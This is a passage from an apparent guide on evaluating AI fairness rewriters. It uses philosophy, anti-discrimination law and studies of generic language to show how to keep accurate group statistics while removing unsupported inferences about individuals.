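C is a poor test of this because the evidence for it is weak. Philosophers mostly use a case from *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011). In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the club's attendants were Black men and very few of its members were Black, so a Black man in the lobby was very likely to be an attendant.

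Gendler points out that ignoring base rates is normally a mistake, as when a doctor interprets a positive test without considering how rare the disease is. Someone who ignores base rates about people for moral reasons risks the same kind of error.

Experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggest that many people do ignore them. His participants accepted that insurers could charge more in riskier neighbourhoods. When they learned that the risk was correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial make-up, most of them, especially the liberals, rejected the same figures.

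Gendler argues that keeping such figures in mind also burdens the people who do so, because the associations arise involuntarily and take effort to suppress. In one set of studies, white students did worse on a test of concentration after talking to a Black experimenter than after talking to a white one. Gendler concludes that in a society structured by race, it seems impossible to be both rational and equitable.

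The part about effort has weaker support now. A 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found almost no sign of the general effect, in which using self-control on one task makes people do worse on the next. People may also know a statistic without thinking of it every time they meet someone.

The part about base rates holds up better, but it applies to what people believe, not to how they treat others. Gendler allows that people could consider the insurance figures and then discount them to share risk fairly. Tetlock's participants could therefore have objected to the price without rejecting the figures. A rewriter that deleted the neighbourhood figures from a report on insurance would remove what both sides were arguing about.

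### Whether moral stakes raise the bar for belief

Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations can affect how much evidence a belief needs. It is attractive because it removes Gendler's conflict between fairness and rationality. If the woman at the club needed more evidence than the mix of staff and members gave her, her belief was unjustified, and she could have been fair to Franklin without being irrational.

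Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, argues that when people have no stronger kind of evidence for a claim than a bare statistic, they may accept it only if being certain of it would not change what they ought to do. Accepting a claim here means taking it for granted and no longer considering that it might be false.

Suppose the woman is 95 percent sure that Franklin is an attendant. Getting her coat sooner is worth 1 point to her, and insulting a member does c points of harm. The expected value of handing him the ticket is

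0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × c

This is positive only if c is below 19. If c is 30, she should wait for someone in uniform, although she should hand over the ticket if she were certain he was an attendant. The 5 percent chance that he isn't one changes what she should do, so she may believe he is probably an attendant but may not take it for granted.

Even a brief insult can deserve 30 points because, on Bolinger's account, the same people suffer the same mistake over and over. The guess is wrong for 5 percent of the Black men in the club, but for a Black member it is wrong every time, and people make similar guesses about him in hotels and restaurants. This pattern limits his chances to be recognised as someone with authority, and each person who relies on race adds to the pattern.

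The same reasoning explains why a court should not hold a company liable for a bus accident just because it runs 90 percent of the town's buses, even though the court might accept an eyewitness who is right only 80 percent of the time. Under a rule based on market share, the court would blame that company for every unexplained accident, whereas an eyewitness's mistakes don't all affect the same party.

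Bolinger also explains why a uniform differs from race. If Franklin had dressed as an attendant for Halloween, he could hardly have complained about the woman's mistake, because he had chosen a signal whose meaning everyone knew. An insurer could make a similar argument for using a driver's record of speeding fines, but not for using the driver's sex.

### Whether the belief itself does the wrong

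*A Tale of Two Doctrines* (Basu, 2021) separates moral encroachment from doxastic wronging, the idea that people can wrong others simply by what they believe about them. *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, also by Basu, defends doxastic wronging with the case of a racist hermit who finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev in some rubbish and concludes that Sanjeev smells of curry. The belief is true, because Sanjeev happens to have just cooked curry, and Sanjeev will never learn of it. Basu thinks the hermit wrongs him anyway, much as a secret affair wrongs a partner who never finds out. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* also argues that such wrongs don't depend on whether the belief is false or unflattering.

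Enoch and Spectre reply in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* that the wrong lies in something connected to the belief, such as the racist attitude behind it, a failure to look for evidence, or the action that follows. In their example, a man who has stopped drinking comes home with someone else's wine on his sleeve. His partner smells it and believes he has started again, which hurts him. But he would be hurt in much the same way if his partner's confidence had only risen from 10 to 80 percent. Moral stakes might be a reason to withhold firm belief, but it's much harder to see how they could be a reason not to update a probability on relevant evidence.

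That objection also bears on hedging. If C wrongs the applicant, changing it to "he will probably crash" may leave most of the wrong in place. Gardiner reports that Sarah Moss, another defender of moral encroachment, holds that even a "probably" can be at fault if the believer forgets that this person may differ from others in the group.

### Whether bad reasoning explains the wrong

Gardiner argues in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* that ordinary standards of evidence are enough to show that the woman at the club was unjustified in taking Franklin for an attendant. All the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. He was also 80, extremely old for an attendant. She focused on his race and overlooked better evidence, as people often do with race and sex.

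Gardiner adds that statistics rarely justify more than a "probably". If 95 percent of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we should conclude that it was probably yellow. Crime statistics usually justify much less. So few people in any group commit robbery that a difference between groups reveals almost nothing about a stranger, which is also why C fails.

Moral encroachment can also have the strange result of permitting a claim while forbidding a better-supported one. Suppose brown eyes are more common among prisoners than among the public. "This prisoner probably has brown eyes" then has better support than the same claim about a random passer-by, but moral encroachment may forbid only the claim about the prisoner, because imprisonment raises the moral stakes. The theory also does not always protect the group concerned. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* describes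 cases in which high stakes make beliefs based on racial generalizations easier to justify.

The natural reply to Gardiner is to ask whether the belief is still wrong once the mistakes are removed. Bolinger notes that hiring more Black attendants would make the woman's guess as probable as anyone likes. Gardiner considers a consultant who sees only a woman's name on a staff list, at a firm where nearly all the women are administrative assistants. Gardiner thinks he may tentatively believe that she is probably one too, as long as he would readily change his mind. This won't persuade someone who thinks even that belief wrongs her, and more data wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

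A grader seldom has to resolve this debate. Everyone in it has grounds to reject C, and B makes no claim about any individual. They could disagree about a hedged note in the applicant's file, such as "other things being equal, he is more likely to crash than a woman of his age". Gardiner's view allows the note if nothing better is available, while Basu's may not. A grader who deletes it on moral grounds should record that the verdict depends on a contested value.

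### Accurate figures applied to the wrong cases

People can reason badly with accurate statistics, whatever the moral stakes. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, argues that anyone who believes a statistic also makes assumptions, usually unstated, about where else it would hold. Munton calls a statistic projectable to the extent that people can reliably extend it to new cases. Someone who extends an accurate statistic that is not projectable makes an error of reasoning.

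Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, based on an interview, illustrates this with Dalmatians. A high proportion of them are infertile, but only because their owners have them neutered. Someone who thought infertility was a feature of the breed might advise a friend not to bother having her Dalmatian spayed. A second example is the long-run effect of immigrants on US public finances, estimated at about $58,000 for each existing immigrant and about $260,000 for each new one. A writer who used the first figure in an article about future arrivals would understate the effect by a factor of more than four.

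B covers licensed drivers in the US in 2024. It may not hold in a country where young men drive less, or after licensing laws change. The difference in D comes from a gene, so a change in US law would not change who inherits it. But the gene is common in much of West and Central Africa and rare in southern Africa, so a clinic whose Black patients mostly come from South African families should not assume the US rate.

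People can also be too reluctant to project. In Hear This Idea's example, social expectations may partly explain why old people sprint more slowly than young people, but old people would still be slower without those expectations. A rewriter would make this mistake if it replaced every inherited difference with a social explanation, as SHARD's rule on comparisons might do to D.

Munton's argument is a good reason to check where a text applies a figure but a weak reason to delete the figure, since readers can project any statistic wrongly, even one about the height of trees. *Lost in (Modal) Space* (Munton, 2023) does offer a reason to neglect some base rates, because following the evidence about how things are may make it harder to learn how they could be. A teacher might set aside the small number of girls in physics classes when judging how many could do well, but anyone who wants to change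 that number has to know it first.

### Being judged as a member of a group

Blum thinks stereotyping does moral damage by distorting perception. People who hold a stereotype see the trait where it is absent, miss signs of its opposite, and think the group's members are more alike than they are. Blum adds that being seen as an individual is an important form of acknowledgement, so all stereotyping is bad in some way, even when it is flattering. C fits this account well because the employee who writes it considers only the applicant's age and sex.

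It is hard to say what treating someone as an individual requires. Suppose the insurer stops using sex and looks only at driving records. A clean record predicts fewer crashes because drivers with clean records have crashed less often, so the insurer is still judging the applicant as a member of a group, though his own conduct put him in it. If the objection applied to all such judgements, it would rule out most of medicine and insurance.

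Beeghly examines the objection in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* and concludes that it should still help explain when and why stereotyping is wrong, but in a more limited role. According to ACLS (2019), a US organisation that funds scholarship, Beeghly's book project argues for a pluralistic theory that reflects the variety of objections to stereotyping.

That approach suits the cases here. C ignores the applicant's record, the woman's mistake at the club adds to a pattern of disrespect, and an ethnic slur degrades people whatever anyone infers from it. The weakness of pluralism is that it lists wrongs without ranking them, so when they conflict, two careful graders may disagree about which matters most.

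People can agree that a practice is wrong before they agree on why. *Racial profiling and cumulative injustice* cites a 2004 Gallup poll in which 67 percent of Americans said police may never treat race as a predictor of crime when deciding which motorists to stop. It adds that philosophers have not yet fully explained what makes this kind of profiling wrong.

### Where the law draws the line

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which lawyers call disparate treatment. An employer can be liable without any hostility towards the group, and relying on accurate statistics about the group is not a defence.

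In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had relied on a true claim about women. Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department made its female employees contribute almost 15 percent more than men. The Court accepted the averages, but Title VII protects individuals, and many of the women who paid extra would not live longer than the average man.

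Congress included a narrow exception for a "bona fide occupational qualification", a trait reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. The exception covers sex, religion and national origin but never race. In 1977 the Supreme Court let Alabama hire only men for some guard jobs in its violent maximum-security prisons. In 1991 it refused to let a battery maker bar fertile women from work with lead. The company was right that lead can harm a fetus, but the risk did not prevent women from making batteries.

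The European Union applied a similar principle to insurance. A 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services required insurers to stop charging women and men different prices, but let member states make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the exception, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in March 2011. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to offer new customers the same premiums regardless of sex.

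The Court did not find the data wrong. It reasoned that the directive treated women and men as comparable for this purpose, and that an exception with no end date would defeat the directive's aim.

Such a rule makes some people pay more. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of young men and young women, and the men cost it €1,500 a year on average and the women €900. A single premium would have to be €1,200 to cover those costs, so each woman would pay €300 more than the average cost for women, and each man would pay €300 less than the average cost for men. Defenders and critics of the ruling can accept the same crash rates and still disagree about who should pay. Defenders say that nobody should pay for a sex they did not choose, while critics say that a careful young woman should not pay for young men's crashes.

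In car insurance, the EU ruling mostly helps young men, whereas *Manhart* helped women. The US and EU courts protected whichever individual was paying more because of sex. In theories like Bolinger's, by contrast, a belief needs more evidence when it adds to a pattern of disadvantage.

A fact about a group can be very useful and still be wrong to use. Gendler quotes an estimate by Farmer and Terrell that making wrongful convictions equally likely across racial groups would lead to about 1,900 more murders a year in the US. The reasoning is that convicting members of a higher-crime group on less evidence would reduce crime but also lead to more wrongful convictions in that group. Even if the estimate were right, no US court could openly demand less proof because of a defendant's race.

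Most of these rules do not apply to general statements of fact. The EU directive excludes education and the content of media and advertising. The exception that the Court struck down even required member states to ensure that the actuarial data were published. European Commission guidelines from December 2011 let insurers keep collecting data on sex for purposes such as estimating their total costs. Insurers may also set prices by factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size, if those factors themselves affect risk. In the US, the Constitution's protection of free speech would cover a newspaper that printed B.

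The law does restrict some statements that are closely tied to a decision. Title VII bans job advertisements that express a preference for one race or sex, apart from the occupational exception. In the 2008 *Feryn* case, the EU court held that a Belgian employer had discriminated by announcing that it would not hire immigrants, even though no rejected applicant had come forward.

Remarks can also be evidence. If a manager writes "she's a young woman, so she'll leave to have children", that note may help the applicant prove why the firm turned her down. A rewriter that cleans up the file after the decision removes that evidence, which protects the firm at the applicant's expense. In records of past decisions, it may be right to flag a sentence like C and keep the original.

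### How true statements do harm

A set of sentences can mislead even when each one is true. Suppose two groups have 10,000 people each, and each group commits 50 burglaries. A newspaper reports 40 of the first group's burglaries and 10 of the second's, naming the group each time. Readers could easily conclude that the first group commits four times as many. A judge that scores one sentence at a time can't detect this, because the false impression comes from which burglaries were reported.

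The British press's Editors' Code addresses part of this problem by requiring journalists to leave out details of an individual's race, religion or sexual orientation unless they are genuinely relevant to the story. Under this rule, a report can mention a suspect's ethnicity when police are looking for him, but most trial reports should leave it out. The rule concerns individuals, so it would not remove a table of crime rates.

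True statistics can also suggest a false cause. Hear This Idea cites Khalil Gibran Muhammad's book *The Condemnation of Blackness*, which describes how people used racial differences in US crime figures to justify discrimination against Black people. Many readers took the figures as evidence about Black people's character rather than as a reason to ask about poverty and policing.

Readers may also take a description of common behavior as a norm. In an experiment at Arizona's Petrified Forest, Robert Cialdini and colleagues put up signs saying that many past visitors had taken wood from the park. Visitors then stole about 8 percent of the marked pieces, compared with about 2 percent when the sign was only a request not to take any. Telling young men how many of their peers speed might backfire in the same way, though the experiment did not involve social groups.

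Another common worry is stereotype threat, the idea that reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group makes them perform worse. This would be a weak reason to delete an accurate statement about test results. Gendler counts stereotype threat among the harms of living with stereotypes, but in 2018 Flore and colleagues tested it in a preregistered study of more than 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students and found no such effect on girls' maths scores.

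### How silence does harm

Deleting a true claim can hurt the group the deletion is meant to protect, as cutting D from a leaflet for couples would. This harm is easy to miss because readers who never saw the claim can't object to its removal.

Pay gaps offer better evidence, because some governments have made employers report them. Denmark began requiring larger firms to report pay by sex in the 2000s. Bennedsen and colleagues compared firms just above and just below the size cutoff and found that reporting narrowed the gap by about two percentage points, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Many men would not see that as a benefit, but women at exempt firms had less information to use when bargaining over pay.

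Avoiding claims about individuals can also hide injustice. Gardiner points out that if Black Americans are overrepresented in prison, then a randomly chosen Black American is more likely to be imprisoned than a randomly chosen white American. Part of the injustice is the effect on each person's prospects. A rewriter that removed every inference from a group to its members would remove Gardiner's point as well as C.

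So the possibility of harm cannot settle the decision alone, since keeping a true claim and removing it can both cause harm. The grader has to judge how likely each harm is in this text and who would suffer it. Printing D in a leaflet on carrier tests informs people who can act on it. Printing it in an article about whether to hire Black workers would invite employers to treat a disease risk as a reason to reject them, so the same sentence would deserve a different verdict there.

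### Questions for the grader

The grader can now work through the following questions. Some have factual or legal answers, and others depend on values that reasonable people disagree about.

| Question | What settles it | Contested values? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text state a group fact, draw a conclusion about a person, or recommend how to treat someone? | The wording and setting | No |
| If it draws a conclusion about a person, does everything known about that person support it? | Evidence | Rarely |
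| If the evidence supports only a "probably", is it still wrong to think this of the person? | A view on what people owe each other in thought | Yes |
| Does the text apply the figure to people or conditions that the data don't cover? | Evidence | No |
| Does the law forbid this use or this statement? | The law of the place | No, though judges may disagree |
| If the use is legal, is it fair? | A view on who should bear a risk, and on how much past injustice matters | Yes |
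| Is the group relevant here, and does the selection of facts mislead? | The purpose of the text and the facts it omits | Partly |
| Are readers likely to infer a false cause or norm? | Evidence about readers, which is often missing | No |
| Who loses if the claim stays, and who loses if it goes? | Evidence | No |
| Which of those losses matters more? | A view on how to weigh them | Yes |

The contested questions hardly apply to B in an article for parents, because the article draws no conclusion about a particular driver and recommends no price. The second question is enough to reject C in an applicant's file.

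The hard cases lie between them, such as an insurer's proposal to use B in setting prices in a US state that allows it. A grader who thinks such prices unfair can say so in a comment on the proposal, and should name the value behind the objection. The objection doesn't justify removing the crash rates, because people who want to argue against the proposal need them too.

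## Rewrite without losing the fact

A grader who objects to an insurer's proposal can comment on it without changing the crash rates. A rewriter has to change the text, but it can usually fix the problem with a smaller edit than deletion. The table lists five edits, starting with the one that removes the least.

| Edit | When to use it | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Add the number, population and date | The claim is supported and useful, but readers can't tell how big the difference is or whom it covers | Nothing |
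| Replace a generic with a comparison of rates | The data support a comparison, but not what readers will infer from the generic | The suggestion that nearly everyone in the group has the trait |
| Name a cause only if there is evidence for it | The text gives a cause, or readers are likely to supply a false one | Any unsupported cause |
| Cut the inference to the individual | The text draws a conclusion about a person that the evidence doesn't support, or that the law or fairness rules out | The conclusion, but not the facts about the person |
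| Delete | The claim is false and no corrected version would help, or it has no use in this text and is likely to do harm | The whole claim |

Whether a claim is true helps determine how to rewrite it. If the claim exaggerates a difference, the rewriter should correct the size. If it is false, correcting it is often more helpful than deleting it, because readers may still need the comparison. The rewriter should send an unsupported claim back to the author, who may have a source. A norm such as "real young men drive fast" can stay in an article that quotes it to criticise it.

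The first three edits require evidence that may not be in the text. A language model that has to add a number without a source may invent the number, and the judges described earlier would probably accept it. A rewriter that can't look up the figure should therefore ask for it and leave the sentence unchanged.

### The four sentences rewritten

Suppose A appears in a driving manual, B in an article for parents, C in an insurer's draft note and D in a leaflet for couples.

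| Sentence | Good rewrite | Bad rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Young men are reckless drivers." | "In the US in 2024, about 22 of every 100,000 licensed male drivers aged 15 to 20 were speeding in a fatal crash, against about 4 of every 100,000 female drivers of that age. Nearly all young men avoided a fatal crash." | "Drivers of every age and sex can be reckless." |
| B: the two crash rates | B unchanged, followed by "Part of the gap exists because young men drive more. Per mile, male drivers aged 16 to 19 had 1.8 times the female rate in 2022." | "Young men have nearly three times as many fatal crashes as young women." |
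| C: "This applicant is a young man, so he will crash." | "The applicant has driven for five years without a claim." | "Because of peer pressure, this applicant is likely to crash." |
| D: sickle cell disease | D unchanged, followed by "The disease is inherited. In 13 states in 2010, about 73 of every 1,000 Black newborns had the gene from one parent, against 3 of every 1,000 White newborns." | "Some research suggests that sickle cell disease might affect certain communities differently." |

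The good rewrite of A drops the word "reckless" but keeps the comparison that the manual's readers can use. Its last sentence helps keep readers from concluding that most young men drive recklessly. The bad rewrite is an example of vague balance. It is true and offends nobody, but it would still be true if young women crashed more.

B didn't need fixing, but the extra sentence helps parents whose son and daughter will drive the same distance. The bad rewrite drops the denominator, which is easy to do when simplifying a sentence.

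The good rewrite of C replaces its conclusion and its reference to sex with the applicant's own record. If he has no record yet, the note should include that fact. C implies, without evidence, that young men are bound to crash. The bad rewrite replaces this with a social explanation that also lacks evidence, and it keeps the unfair prediction about the applicant. SHARD's rule favouring structural explanations could encourage edits like this one.

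A rewriter can make the same mistake in a sentence about the whole group. It might change "Young men crash more because they are reckless by nature" to "Young men crash more because society teaches them to take risks", but the crash data support neither explanation. They do support "Young men crash more, partly because they drive more miles", which names one cause and leaves the rest of the gap unexplained.

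The bad rewrite of D hedges much more than the evidence warrants. Newborn screening has counted these cases, so "might" understates how certain the difference is. The phrase "certain communities" also hides which couples have the most reason to consider a carrier test.

Silent deletion can happen to any of the four. A rewriter can prevent it by showing the author each cut and the reason for it. A chatbot can tell the user that it has left out a comparison. For training data, the developer can log the deleted passages so that someone can restore them if the rule turns out to be wrong.

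### What readers take from the new wording

Small wording changes have little effect. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, Clelland and Haigh (2025) showed 101 adults 18 real headlines, such as "Stroke Patients Recover Arm Use With Virtual Reality". Each participant saw six headlines as published, six in the past tense and six with "some" added, and estimated what percentage of the people described would benefit.

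| Version | Average estimate of the share who benefit |
|---|---|
| Original generic | 54.2% |
| Past tense | 55.0% |
| With "some" | 50.0% |

Adding "some" lowered the estimate by only about four points, and the past tense made no reliable difference. A rewriter that changes A to "Some young men are reckless drivers" may therefore leave much of the reader's impression unchanged while removing any hint of a comparison with young women. The headlines were about medical benefits, so the effect on unwelcome claims about groups could be larger or smaller.

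Research papers are a common source of generics about people. *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020) describes a 2019 study of 1,149 psychology papers from 11 journals. Clelland and Haigh report that almost 90 percent of the papers summarised their results with at least one generic. One example was "Whites and Blacks disagree about how well Whites understand racial experiences". Papers with larger samples were no more likely to use generics, so a sweeping summary does not indicate broad evidence.

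DeJesus and three colleagues then tested how 1,578 people read such summaries. Participants rated findings as more important when the wording was generic than when it was more specific. The most specific versions combined several signals, as in "Some people with dysphoria were less sensitive" followed by "under certain circumstances". In several of the experiments, the past tense alone made no difference to these ratings. A rewriter that summarises a study should therefore describe the people studied, for example "in a survey of 400 US students", rather than rely on a change of tense.

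Readers also dislike uninformative hedges. In *Generics in science communication*, 432 people rated research conclusions, and many also chose the best way to report an invented finding about a treatment. Among the human participants, 64 percent preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6 percent preferred the plain generic. Many disliked "might", and one complained that it "avoids stating anything at all". ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic 52 percent of the time, often because the wording was confident and direct. A rewriter built on such a model could add generics to a text written to avoid them.

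"This study suggests" suits a single study, but it would be misleading for B, which reports a national count.

Readers may not remember even precise wording. Sarah-Jane Leslie and Susan Gelman found in 2012 that both children and adults more often misremember a quantified statement as a generic than a generic as a quantified statement. Someone who reads that many young men speed may later recall that young men speed. Researchers don't yet know whether people fail to store the quantifier, forget it over time or drop it when they recall the sentence.

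Readers may be less likely to remember an exact number as a claim about a whole group if they understand the number. In an experiment with 74 three-year-olds, children who didn't yet know what "five" means often recalled "Five giraffes have purple tongues" as a statement about giraffes in general, while children who knew the number did not. This is slim evidence about adults reading crash rates, but it favours easily understood figures, such as "57 of every 100,000", over "a statistically elevated incidence".

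### Adding a cause or a context

Giving a reason for a generic can change how adults understand it. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), in *Structural thinking about social categories*, told 47 adults about invented groups of immigrants with generics such as "Borunians hold poorly paid jobs". Some generics came with an internal reason, such as a reluctance to do hard jobs with overtime. Others came with a structural reason, such as the complicated paperwork employers must file to hire a Borunian for a well-paid job, and the rest came with no reason. Participants then rated how plausible different meanings of each generic were.

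When participants were given no reason for the trait, they found it more plausible that it came from being Borunian than from the group's position in society. When they were given a structural reason, they found the social explanation more plausible, though they still gave the other some credit. So deleting a well-supported structural cause from a text may push readers back towards an explanation based on the group's nature. A rewriter that removes every mention of discrimination to keep a text neutral would run this risk.

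In another of their experiments, 157 adults saw what percentage of Borunians had a trait before judging whether the generic was true. They accepted it 25 percent of the time when about a quarter of the group had the trait, 74 percent when about half did and 94 percent when about three quarters did. Giving a reason for the trait made no significant difference to these judgements, but it did change whom people expected to share the trait. A structural reason led them to give more weight to whether someone was in the same social position, and an internal reason to whether someone was Borunian.

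The cause a reader assumes for a group's low pay affects what they expect of individuals. A reader who thinks Borunians are poorly paid because of paperwork has a reason to expect something different of a Borunian who has moved to another country, but a reader who blames Borunians' character does not.

However, results for invented groups may not carry over to real ones. Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues (2025) found in *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs* that structural explanations reduced essentialist readings of generics about invented groups but slightly increased them for real groups such as Mexican immigrants. Readers already have beliefs about real groups, and an explanation may only bring those beliefs to mind. This is a reason not to rely on an added cause to make a generic safe. In a separate experiment, generics led to broader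 essentialist beliefs about invented groups than quantified statements did, which supports replacing A with rates.

Rewriting for young children is even harder. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) describes an experiment about Zarpies, the invented people from the earlier picture-book study. Some children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are taught to paint it, while others heard the same explanation about one Zarpie at a time. The children who heard the generic version came to see Zarpies as a more fixed and natural kind, even though the explanation was about teaching.

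Well-meant generics may also increase bias outside the laboratory. Rhodes and colleagues cite a US study in which parents who used more generics about race had children with more racial bias, even though most of these generics were about structural racism, such as "Black people face discrimination". This is a correlation, and parents may talk more about racism after they notice bias in their children. A rewriter for primary-school textbooks would still do better to describe particular people and events, as in "This bank refused loans to Black families in the 1950s", if a source supports the claim.

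A generic can also be accurate in only one place or period, and adults seem to follow such limits well. In *The Scope of Generic Generalizations* (Ritchie, Curiel and colleagues, 2025), 63 adults and 137 children aged four to seven learned about the Sapers, an invented people who mostly wear headbands but wear straw hats on one island. The participants then helped a character make a poster about Sapers either around the world or on the island.

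Adults were much more willing to put "Sapers wear straw hats" on the island poster than on the world poster. Children of six and seven made the same distinction less sharply, and those of four and five accepted the sentence about equally on both. A heading such as "Road safety in the US, 2024" may therefore be enough to show adults that a claim is limited to that place and year, as long as the rewriter keeps the heading with the claim. It is safer to put the place and date in the sentence, because someone may copy it into another document without the heading.

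### When the group is part of the fact

Some developers want a rewriter to remove all trace of a sensitive attribute and change nothing else. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, tested whether this is possible with an attribute unrelated to social groups. They tried to hide whether each of 2,000 Amazon reviews was positive or negative while keeping the rest of its content.

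The best method had GPT-4 list the parts of a review that revealed the reviewer's opinion, then rewrite the review without them. Three people followed the same steps on a smaller set of 152 reviews. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the rewritten reviews to guess the opinion and the type of product, such as a book or a camera.

| Reviews | Opinion guessed correctly | Product type guessed correctly |
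|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 75.7% | 94.5% |
| Rewritten by people | 80.0% | 84.2% |

Guessing would get the opinion right about half the time, so GPT-4 removed only about a third of the signal. The human figures are much less certain because the sample was small, but people clearly found the task hard too. A reviewer who writes that a camera stopped working after two days conveys both a fact and an opinion, and an editor can't hide the opinion without changing the fact.

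GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. The product test is also a weak check on lost content, since a review can lose every detail about battery life and still be recognisable as a camera review. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues removed nearly all the signal by editing the numerical representation of each review instead of its words. But the edited numbers may not correspond to any text a person could write, so this method doesn't help someone who needs a readable article.

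Group information is sometimes much easier to remove than it is in B and D, where the group is part of the claim. A rewriter can delete a name or a pronoun from a job application, although hobbies and schools may still give clues. But replacing "male" and "female" in B with "some drivers" and "other drivers" leaves two numbers that readers can't use. A developer who rewards a rewriter for making groups undetectable will therefore also reward it for destroying statistical comparisons.

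### Check each claim before and after the edit

A better test starts from the facts that should survive. The grader, or a second model, can work through these steps:

1. Before the edit, list the factual claims in the text and split up any sentence that makes several.
2. Mark each claim "keep", "correct" or "remove", with a reason.
3. After the edit, check whether someone who had only the new text could learn each claim marked "keep".
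4. Compare numbers, units, dates and group names separately. Ordinary software can do much of this, and it won't overlook a changed digit.
5. List the claims in the new text and look for any that the original and its sources don't support.
6. Report each lost or invented claim by name.

B contains at least five claims, which makes partial losses visible:

| Claim in B | "Young men have nearly three times as many fatal crashes as young women" | "Some young drivers are at higher risk of a fatal crash" |
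|---|---|---|
| Young men have the higher rate | Kept | Lost |
| Their rate is about 2.8 times as high | Kept, but unclear | Lost |
| The rates are per licensed driver | Lost | Lost |
| The drivers are aged 15 to 20 | Blurred | Blurred |
| The figures are for the US in 2024 | Lost | Lost |

Someone other than the rewriter has to make the list. If the same model makes the list and edits the text, it may leave B out of both for the same reason, and the check won't catch the omission.

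An overall similarity score is quicker but much less reliable. The simplest scores compare which words two texts contain and ignore their order, so if a rewriter swapped the two rates in B, the false version would score as identical to the original. Newer scores compare numerical summaries of meaning produced by a language model. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these still have trouble with small differences in long texts, and that ordinary similarity models are a poor way to find one changed claim among many similar ones.

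Their own method, FiSCo, first splits two responses into claims. It then checks each claim against the other response, in both directions, and labels it as supported, contradicted or neutral, which means neither. The similarity of the two responses is

similarity = (α × supported + β × neutral + γ × contradicted) / all claims checked

The weights α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues initially set β and γ to zero, so when α is 1, the score is the share of claims that the other response supports.

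It is useful to check a rewrite against the original in both directions. Claims in the original that the rewrite doesn't support have been lost, and claims in the rewrite that the original doesn't support, such as an invented cause, have been added. An average score across all claims can still hide an error. If an article makes 20 claims and the rewriter changes only one, the other 19 still match and the average stays high.

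| What happens to B | Supported claims, both directions | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 38 of 39 | 97.4% |
| Blurred to "some young drivers are at higher risk" | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Its two figures swapped | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |

A developer who accepted any rewrite scoring above 90 percent would accept all three. Blurring scores slightly better than deletion because the original supports the vague new sentence, even though the new sentence doesn't support B. The problem is the averaging, so a grader should use the claim-by-claim labels and look at each loss separately.

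FiSCo also has a different purpose from the grader. Xu and colleagues built it to find unequal treatment. It compares a model's answers to questions that differ only in, for example, whether the person is called Jack or Jackie, and counts a meaningful difference between the two sets of answers as bias. That is sensible for career advice, but a leaflet writer who asks about carrier tests for Black couples and then for White couples should get different figures.

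A language model can give different answers to the same question, so Xu and colleagues collect several answers for each group and test whether the differences between groups exceed the ordinary variation within them. Rewriters also vary, so one successful edit doesn't show that a rewriter will keep B the next time. A grader should have the rewriter edit the same passage several times and record how often it keeps each claim.

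## Score the rewrite and test the grader

A record of which claims survive an edit can't be scored until someone decides which losses are mistakes. Graders could decide this in at least four ways, and each fails in some cases.

### Four possible standards

A grader could penalize every generalizing sentence that the rewriter leaves in, true or not. Nobody would have to look up statistics, and people can apply the rule consistently. Davani and colleagues had three people label each sentence, and for English their agreement reached a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence that readers inflate generics also supports such a rule. But a strict version would penalize keeping D, the comparison of sickle cell disease in Black and White newborns, in a leaflet for couples. If the rule covers only statements about whole groups, the grader would also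 miss C, in which an insurer's employee concludes that an applicant will crash because he is a young man.

Penalizing only false claims would protect both B and D, and an author who disagreed with a verdict could reply with data. But this standard fails when true claims are misplaced or selective. A grader applying it would accept D in an article about whether to hire Black workers, and would also accept a newspaper that accurately reports one group's burglaries and leaves out another's.

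People use fairness rewriters to prevent harm, so a grader might score harm directly. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) provides ratings for this. Annotators rated 120 stereotypes about Ukrainian veterans and people displaced within the country from 0 to 100, based on how serious the consequences would be if many people believed them. The claim that other people should decide where members of the group live scored 91, while the claim that they don't want to take part in community life scored 33. With such ratings, a grader can penalize a rewriter more for missing the most harmful stereotypes than for missing mild ones.

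Makovska and colleagues used ratings to measure the perceived harm of the claims, but did not assess whether the claims are statistically true. They cite a 2024 survey in which 86 percent of Ukrainians expected veterans to be psychologically unstable, compared with 50.5 percent of veterans. A ministry planning clinics needs the actual rate of mental illness among veterans, and publishing it might correct an exaggerated belief. A grader who counted only harm would penalize a sentence stating that rate because employers could misuse it, and would give no credit for helping patients.

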